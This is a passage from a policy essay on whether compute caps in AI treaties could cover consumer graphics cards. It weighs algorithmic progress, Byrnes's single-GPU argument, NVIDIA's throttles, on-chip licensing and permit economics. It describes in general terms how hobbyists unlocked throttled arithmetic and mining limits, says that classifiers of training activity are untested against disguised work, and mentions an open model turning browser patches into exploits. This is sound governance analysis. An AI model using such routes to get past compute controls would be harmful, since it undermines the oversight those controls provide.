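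Better models can also make an old computer more capable. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracked the best model that could run on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory, four times as much as an RTX 5090 has. Between May 2024 and May 2026, the best model's score on an index of AI ability rose from 10 to 47, although the laptop's maximum memory stayed the same. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the cost of running a model of a given ability about threefold each year, after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware. Byrnes thinks most of this gain comes from distillation.

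A model that runs on a home GPU may still be impractical to train on one. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, which fits on an RTX 5090, scored 62% on GPQA-Diamond in August 2025. According to Ho, training it took about as much computation as GPT-3, or roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. One RTX 5090 would take about 120 years to do that much computation.

The two lags call for different rules. A training cap can stop a company from making a more capable model, but it doesn't stop people from running a model that has already been released. This could matter for security. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, a downloadable Chinese model, could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) forecast that one RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM 5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, in about 18 months.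 This is one practitioner's forecast, but it is consistent with the progress on laptops.

If a cap stopped the best models from improving, models that run on home computers would probably catch up over the following year or two, as long as companies could still train and release small models. Governments that considered today's best models too dangerous for private use would have to restrict the models themselves.

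### Lower the ceiling, slow the research or finish in time

In a March 2023 essay for Time magazine, Yudkowsky proposed that governments limit the computation anyone could use to train an AI, with no exceptions for armies, and lower the limit as algorithms improved. He gave no figures. The proposal directly addresses the problem of improving algorithms, but its effect on private owners would grow every year. If the threefold rate continued, it would eventually require either a ban on long training runs at home, which officials could hardly detect, or limits on gaming cards.

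MIRI's draft relies more on restricting research into efficient training, including methods designed for consumer hardware, so that the hardware limit need not fall as far. If the restrictions work, they would delay progress more than lowering the limit would. Lowering it from 16 H100s to eight, as the draft would allow, offsets less than eight months of progress if efficiency triples each year. Slowing that gain to 30% a year would delay the arrival of a 10²⁴ FLOP capability on one RTX 5090 by about 17 years. But inspectors would find it harder to keep ideas from spreading than to count chips.

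Plan A accepts that any deal will weaken with time. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that AI that now takes a city-sized data centre to train may later need only academic-grade hardware. Once a dangerous AI could be trained that way, neither the United States nor China could be sure that the other was keeping its word, because anyone could hide a few supercomputers. Alexander thinks this trend could be slowed without much sacrifice, but that stopping it might take authoritarian measures or slower economic growth. He concludes that the two countries should get what they want from the deal within a few decades.

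Expecting the limit to last a few decades is optimistic at current rates of progress. A university cluster of 16 H100s does about 2 × 10²³ FLOP a year, so a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take it 2,500 years. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, the same cluster could do an equivalent run in one year after about seven years of progress. For the limit to last 20 years, the yearly gain would have to stay below about 1.5×, and for 30 years, below 1.3×. Plan A is meant to finish around 2040, so its limit could withstand a yearly gain of about 1.8×. Its designers may expect dangerous AI to need much more than 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, in which case the limit would last longer.

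Plan A also tries to slow the fall in these limits. It would have companies get most of their improvement from more computation and favour algorithms that work only at large scale, which are of little use to a small secret project. But it would also make AI research public. Critics on LessWrong object that if someone found a method that worked well on modest hardware, everyone would have it.

### Whether one gaming card could be enough

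Byrnes thinks this could happen suddenly. He expects today's language models to fall short of human-level AI, and researchers to eventually find a different kind of learning algorithm that needs far less computation. His main evidence is the human brain. The cortex, its outer layer, has a broadly similar structure throughout and learns everything from language to engineering, and the genome that specifies the brain is fairly small. Byrnes infers that there is a relatively simple and powerful algorithm to discover.

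In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he uses the brain's own computation as an upper bound. He puts it at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, close to the 8.3 × 10¹³ that he gives for NVIDIA's RTX 4090. Twenty years of learning at that speed would take

10¹⁴ × (6.3 × 10⁸ seconds) = 6.3 × 10²² FLOP,

about a sixteenth of MIRI's training ban. Byrnes expects the real figure to be lower still. He guesses that one gaming card could be enough to train a human-level AI as well as to run it, with a thousandth of the computation that developers were using for language models in 2022. Google's PaLM, one of the largest models of that year, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousandth of that is almost exactly one year's work for an RTX 5090.

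Comparing a brain with a graphics card is difficult, however. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objected that a card reaches its advertised speed only when multiplying full grids of numbers, whereas most of the brain's connections are idle at any moment. A card simulating a brain could therefore run much slower than advertised. Memory is also a problem, because storing one byte for each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections would fill more than 3,000 RTX 5090s. Byrnes can reply that an efficient algorithm need not copy every connection, but nobody has built one that shows how many it could leave out.

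Others reply that such jumps are rare. If a much better method existed and could earn a fortune, someone would probably have found at least a weaker version of it, and progress would look gradual. Byrnes concedes that profitable technologies seldom make sudden leaps that could have come many years earlier, though he cites exceptions, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He adds that a simple idea can be hard to find, and compares the missing algorithm to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that had long gone unsolved despite a $1 million prize.

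Such jumps are rare, which is a good reason not to base a hardware limit on Byrnes's guess. But if he is right, no limit that exempted gaming PCs would work. He expects that tens of thousands of people or groups could train a superintelligence once the method was known. He also doubts that current efforts to delay AI are helping, because the researchers he worries about work with small models and publish their results.

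## Building graphics cards that do AI badly

If one gaming card might someday train a dangerous AI, governments could have manufacturers make the cards bad at AI, which is milder than banning them. People could still buy as many as they liked. NVIDIA already slows some kinds of work on its gaming cards. Engineers call this kind of deliberate limit a throttle.

NVIDIA's motive for limiting the AI performance of its gaming cards is mostly commercial. In 2020 it launched the RTX 3090 gaming card at $1,499 and the RTX A6000, a workstation card with the same chip design and twice the memory, at about three times that price. If the gaming card did everything equally well, fewer companies would buy the expensive one. IAPS adds that the incentive could reverse if gaming cards became the only product that GPU makers could sell in China's AI market.

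How long a throttle lasts depends heavily on where the manufacturer puts it. A manufacturer can leave circuits out of the silicon, and no update can add them later. It can also slow working circuits through the firmware (software stored on the card) or the driver (the program through which the computer controls the card). The weakest option is to leave the card unchanged and forbid certain uses in the licence terms.

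### Half-speed matrix arithmetic

To multiply two grids of numbers, a chip multiplies pairs of numbers and adds each result to a running total. Neural networks tolerate rounding of the numbers being multiplied, but rounding the total does more harm. One common 16-bit format skips from 2,048 to 2,050, so when the chip adds 1 to a total of 2,048, the result is rounded back to 2,048, no matter how many times the chip repeats the addition. Most training therefore multiplies 16-bit numbers but keeps the total in 32 bits.

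GeForce cards do 16-bit calculations half as fast with 32-bit totals as with 16-bit totals. HMC-Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Full Specs* lists that card at 419 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit totals and 209.5 trillion with 32-bit totals. Comparisons with the H100 normally use the second figure as the card's 16-bit speed. According to TechSpot's *Modders unlock hidden AI power on Nvidia RTX 20-, 30-, and 40-series* (2026), workstation cards with the same chips, such as the RTX A6000, run at full speed. The gaming cards have the circuits to do the same, but a setting limits their speed.

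In October 2026 independent programmers released software that removes this limit on three generations of cards. Their tests show uneven gains:

- On an RTX 3090 Ti, speed in one 16-bit format rose from 87.5 to 157.4 trillion FLOP/s, or 80%.
- On an RTX 4090, the peak rate doubled from 165.6 to 331.6 trillion, but real matrix calculations ran only 12% to 34% faster.
- On an RTX 2080 Ti, matrix calculations ran 36% to 64% faster.

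With the throttle removed, chatbots write at about the same speed, because that depends on memory speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 20, 30, and 40-series GPUs hacked*. They read a prompt 14% to 36% faster. TechSpot expects the largest benefits in image generation and fine-tuning. Games barely use 32-bit totals, so the throttle and its removal have almost no effect on them.

The limit lasted eight years on the RTX 2080 Ti and four on the RTX 4090. That is a good result for a measure meant to protect sales, since few companies would build a business on unofficial software. Enforcing a compute cap is harder, because once somebody publishes a way around a software throttle, every owner of that generation of cards can use it, including the few people the cap was meant to stop.

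Unlocking also makes hardware harder to count. The US export rules avoid the problem because they use a chip's highest score. The RTX 4090's total processing performance of about 5,285 already comes from the faster mode (330.3 trillion × 16 bits), so removing the throttle doesn't change it. MIRI's draft treaty counts 16-bit speed without specifying how many bits the running total should have. Fifty RTX 4090s have 1,200 GB of memory, just below the treaty's limit of 1,280 GB, and a throttled speed of about 8,300 trillion FLOP/s, roughly half the limit of 15,824 trillion. Without the throttle, their peak speed is about 16,500 trillion, which is over the limit. If gaming cards count as AI chips, installing software that removes the throttle could therefore make the cluster illegal.

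### Missing circuits and missing links

NVIDIA limits 64-bit arithmetic on its consumer graphics cards by building few units for it into the chips. Weather models and fluid simulations often need 64-bit numbers, while games manage with 32 bits or fewer. HWCooling's *Blackwell* explains that each block of the RTX 50 series' chips has 128 ordinary arithmetic units and only two for 64-bit work, so the cards do 64-bit arithmetic at one sixty-fourth of their 32-bit speed. The RTX 5090 reaches 1.64 trillion FLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic, compared with 34 trillion for an H100.

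An earlier version of this limit left the circuits in place. In 2013 NVIDIA sold two gaming cards with the same chip design, the GTX Titan and the GTX 780. The Titan could do 64-bit arithmetic at a third of its 32-bit speed, and the 780 at a twenty-fourth. NVIDIA later left most of the 64-bit units out of its gaming chips, which also saved space. Software can't restore the missing units, but scientists can imitate 64-bit arithmetic with several lower-precision operations if they accept the extra work.

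Direct links between cards show the same difference. The RTX 3090 and 3090 Ti were the last GeForce cards with a connector for NVLink. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2022 that the company had used the space for more AI processing, so it has not consistently tried to make gaming cards worse at AI. The loss of the connector hurt people who trained models on several cards much more than gamers, because few new games could use two cards. NVIDIA's driver also stopped RTX 4090s from exchanging data directly through their PCIe slots. In 2024 a small AI company published a modified driver that restored this ability, but nobody has restored the NVLink connector.

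### The licence that bars data centres

Since late 2017, the licence for NVIDIA's GeForce driver has barred its use in data centres, except for blockchain processing, including cryptocurrency mining. The ban does not affect home users or slow the card. A company that ignores it takes a legal risk, and IAPS suggested raising that risk by cancelling warranties and technical support for cards in data centres. TweakTown reported that RTX 5090s were going into AI servers in bulk in September 2026, which suggests that many buyers accept the risk.

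Licence terms may deter a large company with lawyers and a reputation to protect, but they do little to stop a buyer who is already secretly violating a treaty.

### The limit on Ethereum mining

NVIDIA's most ambitious throttle slowed cryptocurrency mining on its gaming cards. Miners were buying the cards in bulk to earn Ethereum, so in February 2021 NVIDIA released the RTX 3060 with a limit that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved its speed. The check relied on the chip, the firmware and the driver. In May NVIDIA extended the limit to newly made RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 cards, which it labelled "Lite Hash Rate". It also sold separate mining cards with no monitor ports.

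The mining limit failed in stages. Within weeks of the RTX 3060's release, NVIDIA accidentally left the limit out of a test driver it published. By the autumn, mining programs had recovered about 70% of a card's full speed, and in May 2022, after about 14 months, they recovered all of it. Ethereum ended mining that September.

Ethereum mining should have been easy to restrict. Every Ethereum miner ran the same algorithm and no game used it, so NVIDIA could slow mining without slowing games. Gamers who also mined Ethereum lost half their mining income, but they could still mine other cryptocurrencies at full speed. AI is harder to target because it has no single algorithm to detect. However, thousands of people could make money immediately by defeating the mining limit, which may be why it was defeated so much sooner than the half-speed limit on matrix arithmetic.

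### Satellite receivers and thermal cameras

Two older consumer products have had built-in limits for decades. Satellite navigation receivers can guide missiles as well as cars, so export rules restricted those that worked at very high speed and altitude. Manufacturers responded by making receivers that stop reporting a position above about 1,000 knots (515 metres per second) or 18,000 metres. Current American rules set the speed threshold at 600 metres per second. The limit is normally in the receiver's firmware.

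Drivers and hikers never notice the speed and altitude limits on GPS receivers, but hobbyists who send up weather balloons do, because the balloons can climb to 30,000 metres. Some receivers cut out when either limit is passed. Others cut out only when both are passed, so they work all the way up on a slow balloon. Balloonists learned which models to buy, and people have also built receivers that run their own software and have no cut-off.

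Thermal cameras show heat, which helps builders find missing insulation and soldiers find targets. American export rules largely exempt uncooled cameras that show no more than 9 frames a second, so many cheap models run at exactly that rate. The picture stutters when the user turns quickly, but this matters little when checking a window for leaks. The rules also exempt certain cameras built into cars if a mechanism disables the camera once someone removes it from the vehicle.

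Some camera limits have been bypassed. In 2013 hobbyists discovered that the cheapest handheld model from the American manufacturer FLIR had the same sensor as one that cost several times as much, and they restored the cheaper camera's full resolution. FLIR had imposed that limit for commercial reasons.

These products are poor models for restricting graphics cards. A receiver already calculates its speed and altitude, which are the quantities the rule limits, but a GPU can't measure whether a multiplication is for a picture or a language model. Graphics cards can also share a calculation, so a buyer can make up for slow cards by using more of them, which doesn't work with slow cameras. Throttling GPUs therefore makes a training run more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

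### Why a limit on AI slows games

Games depend on the Tensor Cores for DLSS, the feature that has a neural network fill in most of the picture. Besides sharpening each frame, DLSS can generate whole new ones. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 50 Series* page describes up to five generated frames for every frame that the card draws. In the "performance" setting, the card draws half the width and half the height of the final picture. Combined with the extra frames, the share of pixels it draws in the ordinary way is

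1/4 × 1/6 = 1/24.

The neural network supplies the other 23. A severe limit on the Tensor Cores would therefore be obvious to anyone playing a game. Suppose sharpening one frame takes 1.5 milliseconds. A game that draws 120 frames a second has 8.3 milliseconds for each. If the Tensor Cores ran ten times slower, the sharpening would take 15 milliseconds, and the game could not maintain that frame rate even if everything else were instantaneous.

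NVIDIA's existing throttles avoid this by being selective or mild. The half-speed limit applies to a kind of arithmetic that training needs and games rarely use, so it comes closer than any other throttle so far to slowing only training. The RTX 5090D, made for China, does AI arithmetic 29% slower than the RTX 5090 and runs games almost as well. But if algorithms become three times as efficient every year, they make up for a 29% loss of speed in less than four months.

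Removing the Tensor Cores would not disable training either. According to HMC-Tech, the RTX 5090's ordinary cores can do 104.8 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, half of what the Tensor Cores manage with 32-bit totals. At a threefold yearly gain, better algorithms would make up a halving in

ln 2 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 0.63 years,

or less than eight months. The loss would be larger for training at 8 bits, where the Tensor Cores are four times as fast as the ordinary ones, but fifteen months of progress would cover that too. Manufacturers cannot slow the ordinary cores by much, because those cores draw the game.

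A card could instead slow down only when it appears to be training a model, as cards with the mining limit did when they detected Ethereum mining. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews work in which a classifier identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. The classifier used signals such as power consumption and memory traffic from a cooperative computing centre. Nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against people who disguise their work.

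Even that accuracy would be too low for home computers. Suppose that one session in 1,000 is AI training and that the classifier misjudges about 5% of training sessions and 5% of all others. In 100,000 sessions, it would correctly slow 95 and wrongly slow 4,995, so about 98% of the slowdowns would affect games, video editing and other work that isn't AI training. A manufacturer could spare most gamers by setting the classifier to act only after days of continuous activity, but it would still slow down people who render films or run scientific simulations.

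### Plan A's redesigned chips

Plan A keeps two measures for consumer hardware in reserve: tradable permits, and chips redesigned so that they cannot train AI. The trigger for using them is consumer computing power reaching about twice today's level, which would happen in the mid-2030s at current growth rates. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander adds that governments could combine the measures by requiring permits for ordinary chips and leaving redesigned ones unlimited. He thinks a temporary tax on ordinary chips might be needed until the redesigned ones are ready, after which taxes and limits could end.

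That timetable is tight. In AI 2040's *Plan A*, the United States and China reach their deal in 2029. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering and another four years to deploy it widely enough. If the redesign took as long and began with the deal, the new chips would come into wide use between mid-2034 and 2037, around the time the trigger arrived or somewhat after.

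Alexander does not say what the engineers would change. Slower arithmetic alone would not produce a chip that could run a game's neural network but not train one, because training and running a model use the same multiplications. Less memory would help. Training takes about 16 bytes per weight, so a card with 8 GB could train a model of only about 500 million weights by itself. But games also use that memory, and owners could still split a larger model among several cards.

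### Limits on links between chips

Slowing the links between chips would affect gamers least, because nearly every gaming PC has only one graphics card. Ansari describes an idea from a US government request for comment to keep communication between chips below 1 GB/s outside an approved group. A related design would allow fast links only within a fixed set of chips.

But 1 GB/s is fast for home training. It equals 8,000 Mbit/s, 40 times the speed of the 200 Mbit/s connection in Pluralis's example. At that speed, a 20 GB update would take 20 seconds. A limit would have to be slower than ordinary broadband to stop such projects. Ansari found no quantitative study of what speed would prevent frontier training while still permitting legitimate supercomputing.

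A graphics card also needs a fast connection to its own computer to load textures and scenery, so the limit would have to slow traffic between cards without slowing that connection.

### Permits and on-chip checks

A manufacturer could require a permit for large jobs instead of making the card slow. A signed driver, which carries a cryptographic signature that the card can verify, would run large jobs only with a valid permit. The owner could copy the permit onto the computer as a file, so the computer would not need an internet connection. However, whoever issued the permits could block large jobs on every machine that relied on them.

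One design that Ansari reviews scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which stops part of it when the permit runs out. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would take

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors,

or 0.5% of an H100. Another scheme would cut a chip to 1% of its performance when its licence expired. An RTX 5090 in that state would do about 1 trillion FLOP/s at 32 bits, less than a PlayStation 4 from 2013.

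Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D (plausible, but with no working prototype) and speculative. These are the ratings that bear most on chip design:

| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Limits on links, built into the chip | Speculative |
| Limits on cluster size, imposed outside the chip | Near-term |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
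| Off-switches in the chip | Requires R&D |
| Remote slowdown | Requires R&D; politically speculative |
| Licence checks using existing security features | Near-term |
| Licence checks that could resist a hostile state | Requires R&D |

The ratings concern AI chips, and home computers would be harder to secure. Ansari argues that governments should aim for hardware that reveals tampering, because tamper-proof hardware is unrealistic. That works in a data centre that inspectors visit, but a broken seal inside a gaming PC would go unnoticed unless someone inspected it.

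*What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, a 2026 proposal, would have NVIDIA's software check the model instead of the amount of computation. The software would load a model only if it came with a safety certificate, much as browsers check the certificates of websites. This could block harmless experiments, so the proposal suggests applying it only to dangerously powerful models. But the software would need a way to tell how powerful an unfamiliar file was, and nobody yet knows how to certify reliably that a model is safe. A commenter preferred a check built into the chip, like the one that stops iPhones from running unapproved software.

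### New cards and cards already sold

A change to the chip affects only cards made after the change. NVIDIA's mining limit also applied only to new cards in practice, and those already sold kept their full speed. A driver update can reach older cards, but only if their owners install it. Gamers often do because new games need new drivers, but someone training a model on an offline machine doesn't have that reason to update.

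The certificate proposal accepts that older cards would escape its check and relies on them being inefficient for the largest new models. That may hold for a few years, but old gaming cards stay useful for a long time. TechSpot describes a used RTX 3090, from 2020, as the usual choice for running AI at home in late 2026. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, then after six years one unthrottled card would do work that had needed 729 (3⁶) such cards at the start, as long as the model still fitted in its memory.

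## Production caps, taxes and scarcity

Redesigning chips takes years, so a government that wanted faster results could tax ordinary graphics cards and computers or limit their production. New hardware would cost more, but people would not have to register their PCs or let inspectors into their homes.

### How Plan A's consumer cap would work

Under Plan A, governments would leave consumer hardware alone at first. Scott Alexander's account in Astral Codex Ten implies the following sequence:

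1. Governments watch the production of consumer hardware, such as phones and laptops, and act only if it is heading for about twice its current level.
2. They then cap the production of ordinary chips and issue permits up to that limit. A manufacturer that wants to make more has to buy permits from one that needs fewer.
3. Manufacturers can make as many redesigned chips, which cannot train AI, as they like.
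4. Once redesigned chips are widely available, the taxes and limits end.

The trigger is tied to Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of today's phones and computers. If the world had twice as many, the same project would need only 2.5 to 5% of them, which would be easier to gather unnoticed.

Alexander expects production to reach the trigger in the mid-2030s at current growth rates. Doubling in nine years requires growth of about 8% a year. In an AI-driven boom with 25% growth, production would double in just over three years.

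His account refers to both hardware production and computing power, and a cap would have to specify which it limits. A cap on the number of devices would still let each device get faster. A fixed cap on total computing power would allow fewer devices each year as they got faster. If new cards were 10% faster each year, manufacturers could sell only about half as many after seven years.

### What a permit adds to the price

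Suppose manufacturers can make and sell a graphics card for $500, including a normal profit, and people would buy 50 million a year at that price. They would spend $25 billion in total. Now a government issues only 40 million permits. If buyers still spend $25 billion, the price becomes

$25 billion ÷ 40 million = $625.

A permit is therefore worth $125. Manufacturers would add $125 to the price of each card even if they received the permits free, because they could sell the permits instead. Free permits would therefore give manufacturers $5 billion a year. If the government auctioned the permits, it could return that money to the public.

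The effect on each buyer also depends on whether a permit covers one device or an amount of computing power. The table compares a permit of $125 per device with a charge of $50 per 1,000 points of TPP, the measure of computing power in the US export rules. The charges and the laptop's price are invented, and the graphics card prices are launch prices. The laptop's TPP counts only its AI processor.

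| Product | Price before permit | TPP | Permit per device | Permit by TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot+ laptop | $800 | 320 | $125 (16%) | $16 (2%) |
| RTX 5070 | $549 | 1,976 | $125 (23%) | $99 (18%) |
| RTX 5090 | $1,999 | 6,704 | $125 (6%) | $335 (17%) |

A charge per device falls hardest on people buying cheap computers, who are the least likely to train AI. A charge based on TPP would be fairer to them, but it would give manufacturers a reason to design chips that have a low TPP and still train models well.

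Permits also cost more if demand keeps growing while the cap stays fixed. Suppose the cap does not bind at first and total spending grows with demand. At 8% growth a year, a permit for the $500 card would cost about $130 after three years. At 30% a year, it would cost about $600.

Plan A would let total production of robots and AI computing grow no more than fourfold a year, according to a passage quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review on LessWrong. In the plan's scenario, the right to make one robot costs about $200,000 by 2032, and the reviewer expects the real price to be higher. Even a cap that allows very fast growth can therefore make permits expensive if demand grows faster.

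Under a tax, unlike a production cap, the government sets the charge and the market determines how many devices people buy. Buyers would find a tax more predictable, but the government could not be sure that the tax would keep production below the danger level. Tariffs, which are taxes on imports, may soon raise the price of consumer hardware for unrelated reasons. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers* described such a plan in August 2026.

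Permits could instead apply to AI companies' use of computing power. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes a market in such permits to reward efficiency, partly because the cost of computing has marginalised academics and smaller companies. A cap on consumer hardware could make that problem worse, since many of them can afford only cheap graphics cards.

### Whether it would be a modest tax

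Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that the tax would be ordinary and temporary. It would hold demand at roughly its 2034 level until redesigned chips were ready, and governments might never need it without an AI-driven boom.

He also expects the general fall in prices to far outweigh the cost of Plan A's rules for AI chips, which he guesses at a few percent. He says the price of a given amount of AI chip performance falls by about 30% a year, which would cancel out even a 25% tax in less than eight months. But this argument is weaker for a consumer cap, because inspections and paperwork add a limited cost to each chip, whereas the price of a permit rises until enough buyers give up. Consumer hardware prices have also risen recently.

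Several commenters on Alexander's post were unconvinced, including one who wrote that her husband already couldn't buy a new computer and that the plan would stop him from ever buying a useful one again. That overstates the effect, because a cap at twice current output would let manufacturers sell more hardware than they do now. Prices would be higher than they would be without the cap, but not necessarily higher than today's.

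Another commenter had built a home computer from old server parts, which were much cheaper than new parts of the same power, and worried about losing access to such machines. This objection is harder to answer, because Plan A would require permission to resell AI chips, so retired data-centre hardware might never reach hobbyists, whatever happened to the tax on new laptops. The commenter would accept restrictions only on hardware too powerful to run at home, with a limit that rose as technology improved.

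A third commenter thought that, at worst, gamers would have to settle for slightly less realistic graphics for a while. That may well be true of a short, mild cap. But if demand were growing by 30% a year and the redesign ran late, many people could not afford the graphics card they wanted.

### The mining boom of 2020 to 2022

NVIDIA launched the RTX 3080 gaming card at $699 in September 2020, and it sold out almost immediately. People stuck at home during the pandemic wanted new computers, components were scarce, and by early 2021 cryptocurrency miners were buying cards in bulk. The website 3DCenter, which tracked shop prices in Germany and Austria, found in May 2021 that NVIDIA's newest cards cost about three times their list price on average. Prices did not return to roughly normal until mid-2022.

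The market-research firm Jon Peddie Research estimated that miners and speculators bought about 700,000 cards in the first quarter of 2021, a quarter of the total. If spending by everyone else had stayed the same, losing a quarter of the supply would have raised prices by only a third. Prices tripled because other demand had also grown and many buyers were willing to pay far more than list price. The $125 permit price in the example could therefore be much too low in the short run.

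Gamers without much money lost the most, even though manufacturers had not cut production of graphics cards. NVIDIA's gaming revenue rose 61% to $12.5 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2022. Manufacturers kept increasing supply until demand collapsed, and in August 2022 NVIDIA took a charge of about $1.3 billion, mostly for excess stock. Under a production cap, manufacturers could not have responded to high prices by making more cards.

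### The RTX 4090 in China

The American export rules of October 2023 covered the RTX 4090, which had an official price in China of 12,999 yuan, or about $1,800. Prices there rose quickly, and press reports described listings of up to 50,000 yuan, nearly four times the official price, though such asking prices exaggerate what most buyers paid. American buyers were also affected, although the rule did not restrict them. By December, the cheapest RTX 4090s in the United States had risen from about $1,600 to around $2,000.

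Some of the Chinese demand came from AI companies. Workshops moved the chips from gaming cards to boards with coolers suited to servers. IAPS judged that Chinese buyers still had partial legal access to consumer GPUs and some access through illegal trade.

For gamers, the worst of the shortage lasted less than three months. At the end of December NVIDIA announced the slightly slower RTX 4090D for China at the same official price of 12,999 yuan, so anyone who wanted a very fast gaming card could buy that instead. This supports Plan A's idea of leaving redesigned chips unlimited, but the 4090D was easy to produce because it only had to be about 11% slower by the official measure. A chip that could run games but not train AI would be much harder to design.

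### The shortage of 2026

The present shortage began with memory, as enormous demand from AI data centres reduced supplies of GDDR6 and GDDR7, the types used on graphics cards. In August PC Partner, which makes Zotac graphics cards, warned that shortages of entry-level cards would get worse in the second half of the year, according to TechSpot's *PC Partner warns entry-level GPU shortages will get worse*.

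NVIDIA had already raised its prices several times. In *NVIDIA Hikes Graphics Card Prices For The Third Time This Year*, Saleem (2026) reported in July that the latest increase was as much as 30% and affected many more models than the one in May. Shelves emptied as rumours spread. In *NVIDIA & AMD Graphics Card Prices See Massive Increase in China*, Mujtaba (2026) reported the same month that shops in China had begun stockpiling cards because they expected memory to cost even more. Such hoarding makes a shortage worse, and announcing a production cap could cause it years before the cap took effect.

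Prices also rose outside China. TechSpot's *Graphics Card Prices Are Rising Fast (Again)* tracked prices in ten countries and found that NVIDIA's GeForce cards were the worst affected. An analyst cited in Tom's Hardware's *PC Partner warns of rising GPU prices and budget card shortages* suggests that manufacturers are raising prices by more than their memory costs justify.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Nvidia Reportedly Cuts Gaming GPU Supply by Up to 30%* that one American listing for the RTX 5090 was above $6,200 at the start of December, more than three times the official price. Faisal also relays a claim from a Chinese trade forum that NVIDIA will supply 20 to 30% fewer gaming GPUs between November and January. NVIDIA has not confirmed this, and the cut may apply only to China. But the card maker Colorful raised the price it charges distributors for an RTX 5080 by about $420 in November,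 or 42% of the card's $999 launch price.

People with small budgets have again lost the most. Faisal reports that manufacturers have been steering distributors towards the RTX 3050 and RTX 3060, designs from 2022 and 2021, because newer cards are running short. Buyers who want a cheap new card may therefore end up with a five-year-old design, while rich enthusiasts can still get an RTX 5090.

### Why a planned cap would be different

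None of these shortages was planned, and most buyers expected them to end. Someone with a working computer could wait a year for prices to fall. Under a permanent cap, waiting would not help, so more people might pay the higher price straight away. But a government could announce the number of permits years in advance, giving manufacturers time to adjust and shops less reason to hoard.

Plan A's cap would also begin with output near twice today's level, whereas in 2026 buyers are competing for cards that were already scarce. In all three shortages, the extra money buyers paid went to manufacturers, shops and resellers. A government that auctioned permits could collect that money and give it back, for instance as a discount for people buying their first computer.

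The 2023 episode is the only one of the three that a government caused deliberately. It involved one model, which had a close substitute, in one country, so it is weak evidence about the effects of a worldwide limit on every ordinary chip. The three episodes are better evidence about the short term, when buyers have few alternatives and prices can triple within months.

### Whether a cap on AI would make graphics cards cheaper

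AI demand already restricts the supply of consumer hardware, even without a cap. Gamers account for a small share of the business of the factories and memory suppliers they depend on. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, NVIDIA earned $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion in revenue from data centres. Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, calculates this share at about 93%. The remaining $8.2 billion includes more than games. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports that NVIDIA's commitments to suppliers and customers have climbed to $540 billion.

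Consumer GPUs sell for far less than AI chips relative to their chip area. An H100's chip is about as large as three RTX 5070 chips, but the H100 sold for about $31,000 at 2025 prices, while three RTX 5070 cards cost $1,647 at their launch price. The H100 needs more expensive memory and packaging, but those don't account for a nineteenfold difference. A company with a limited supply of silicon will therefore use it for AI first.

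A limit on AI data centres could make graphics cards cheaper. Factories would have spare capacity, memory makers could return to making GDDR, and companies would stop filling servers with RTX 5090s. The end of Ethereum mining in 2022 is a small precedent. Miners sold their used cards, and manufacturers were already cutting prices to clear unsold stock.

NVIDIA's revenue outside data centres has grown by roughly 40%, from about $5.8 billion a year earlier. This seems to count against the idea that AI is leaving the consumer market short of cards, but prices are rising so fast that NVIDIA could earn 40% more from fewer cards. The total also includes workstation cards and chips for cars.

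The effect on gaming card prices would depend on the kind of cap. A rule that limited AI chips but exempted gaming cards could make the cards more expensive, because AI companies would buy them as a substitute. That happened in China in 2023. To help gamers, a cap would have to stop large AI projects from switching to consumer hardware, for example by counting gaming cards in a large cluster towards its total computing power.

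*Plan A by AI 2040* would probably bring gamers little relief from scarcity because it slows the growth of AI computing without stopping it. It gives the United States a 2032 limit of 5 billion H100-equivalents, about 15 for every American. Making that many chips would take far more factory capacity and memory than AI uses now. MIRI's draft treaty would reduce demand for chips more because it bans large training runs, but people could keep using existing models, and companies would still need chips to run them.

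Any fall in prices might also be temporary. Gaming cards share much of their design with AI chips, so AI customers help pay for the research behind them. If that revenue disappeared, NVIDIA might release new gaming cards less often, and memory companies might cancel planned factories. Existing capacity would still be useful for several years, but if manufacturers used it to make more consumer hardware, production would double sooner and Plan A's consumer cap would take effect sooner.

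## Who else uses this hardware: games, rendering, science, mining and small laboratories

Higher prices would affect everyone who buys a graphics card. A ceiling on capacity would affect only people and organisations with a lot of hardware, but it would apply however the chips are used, so a laboratory that simulates proteins could face the same rules as a company that trains chatbots.

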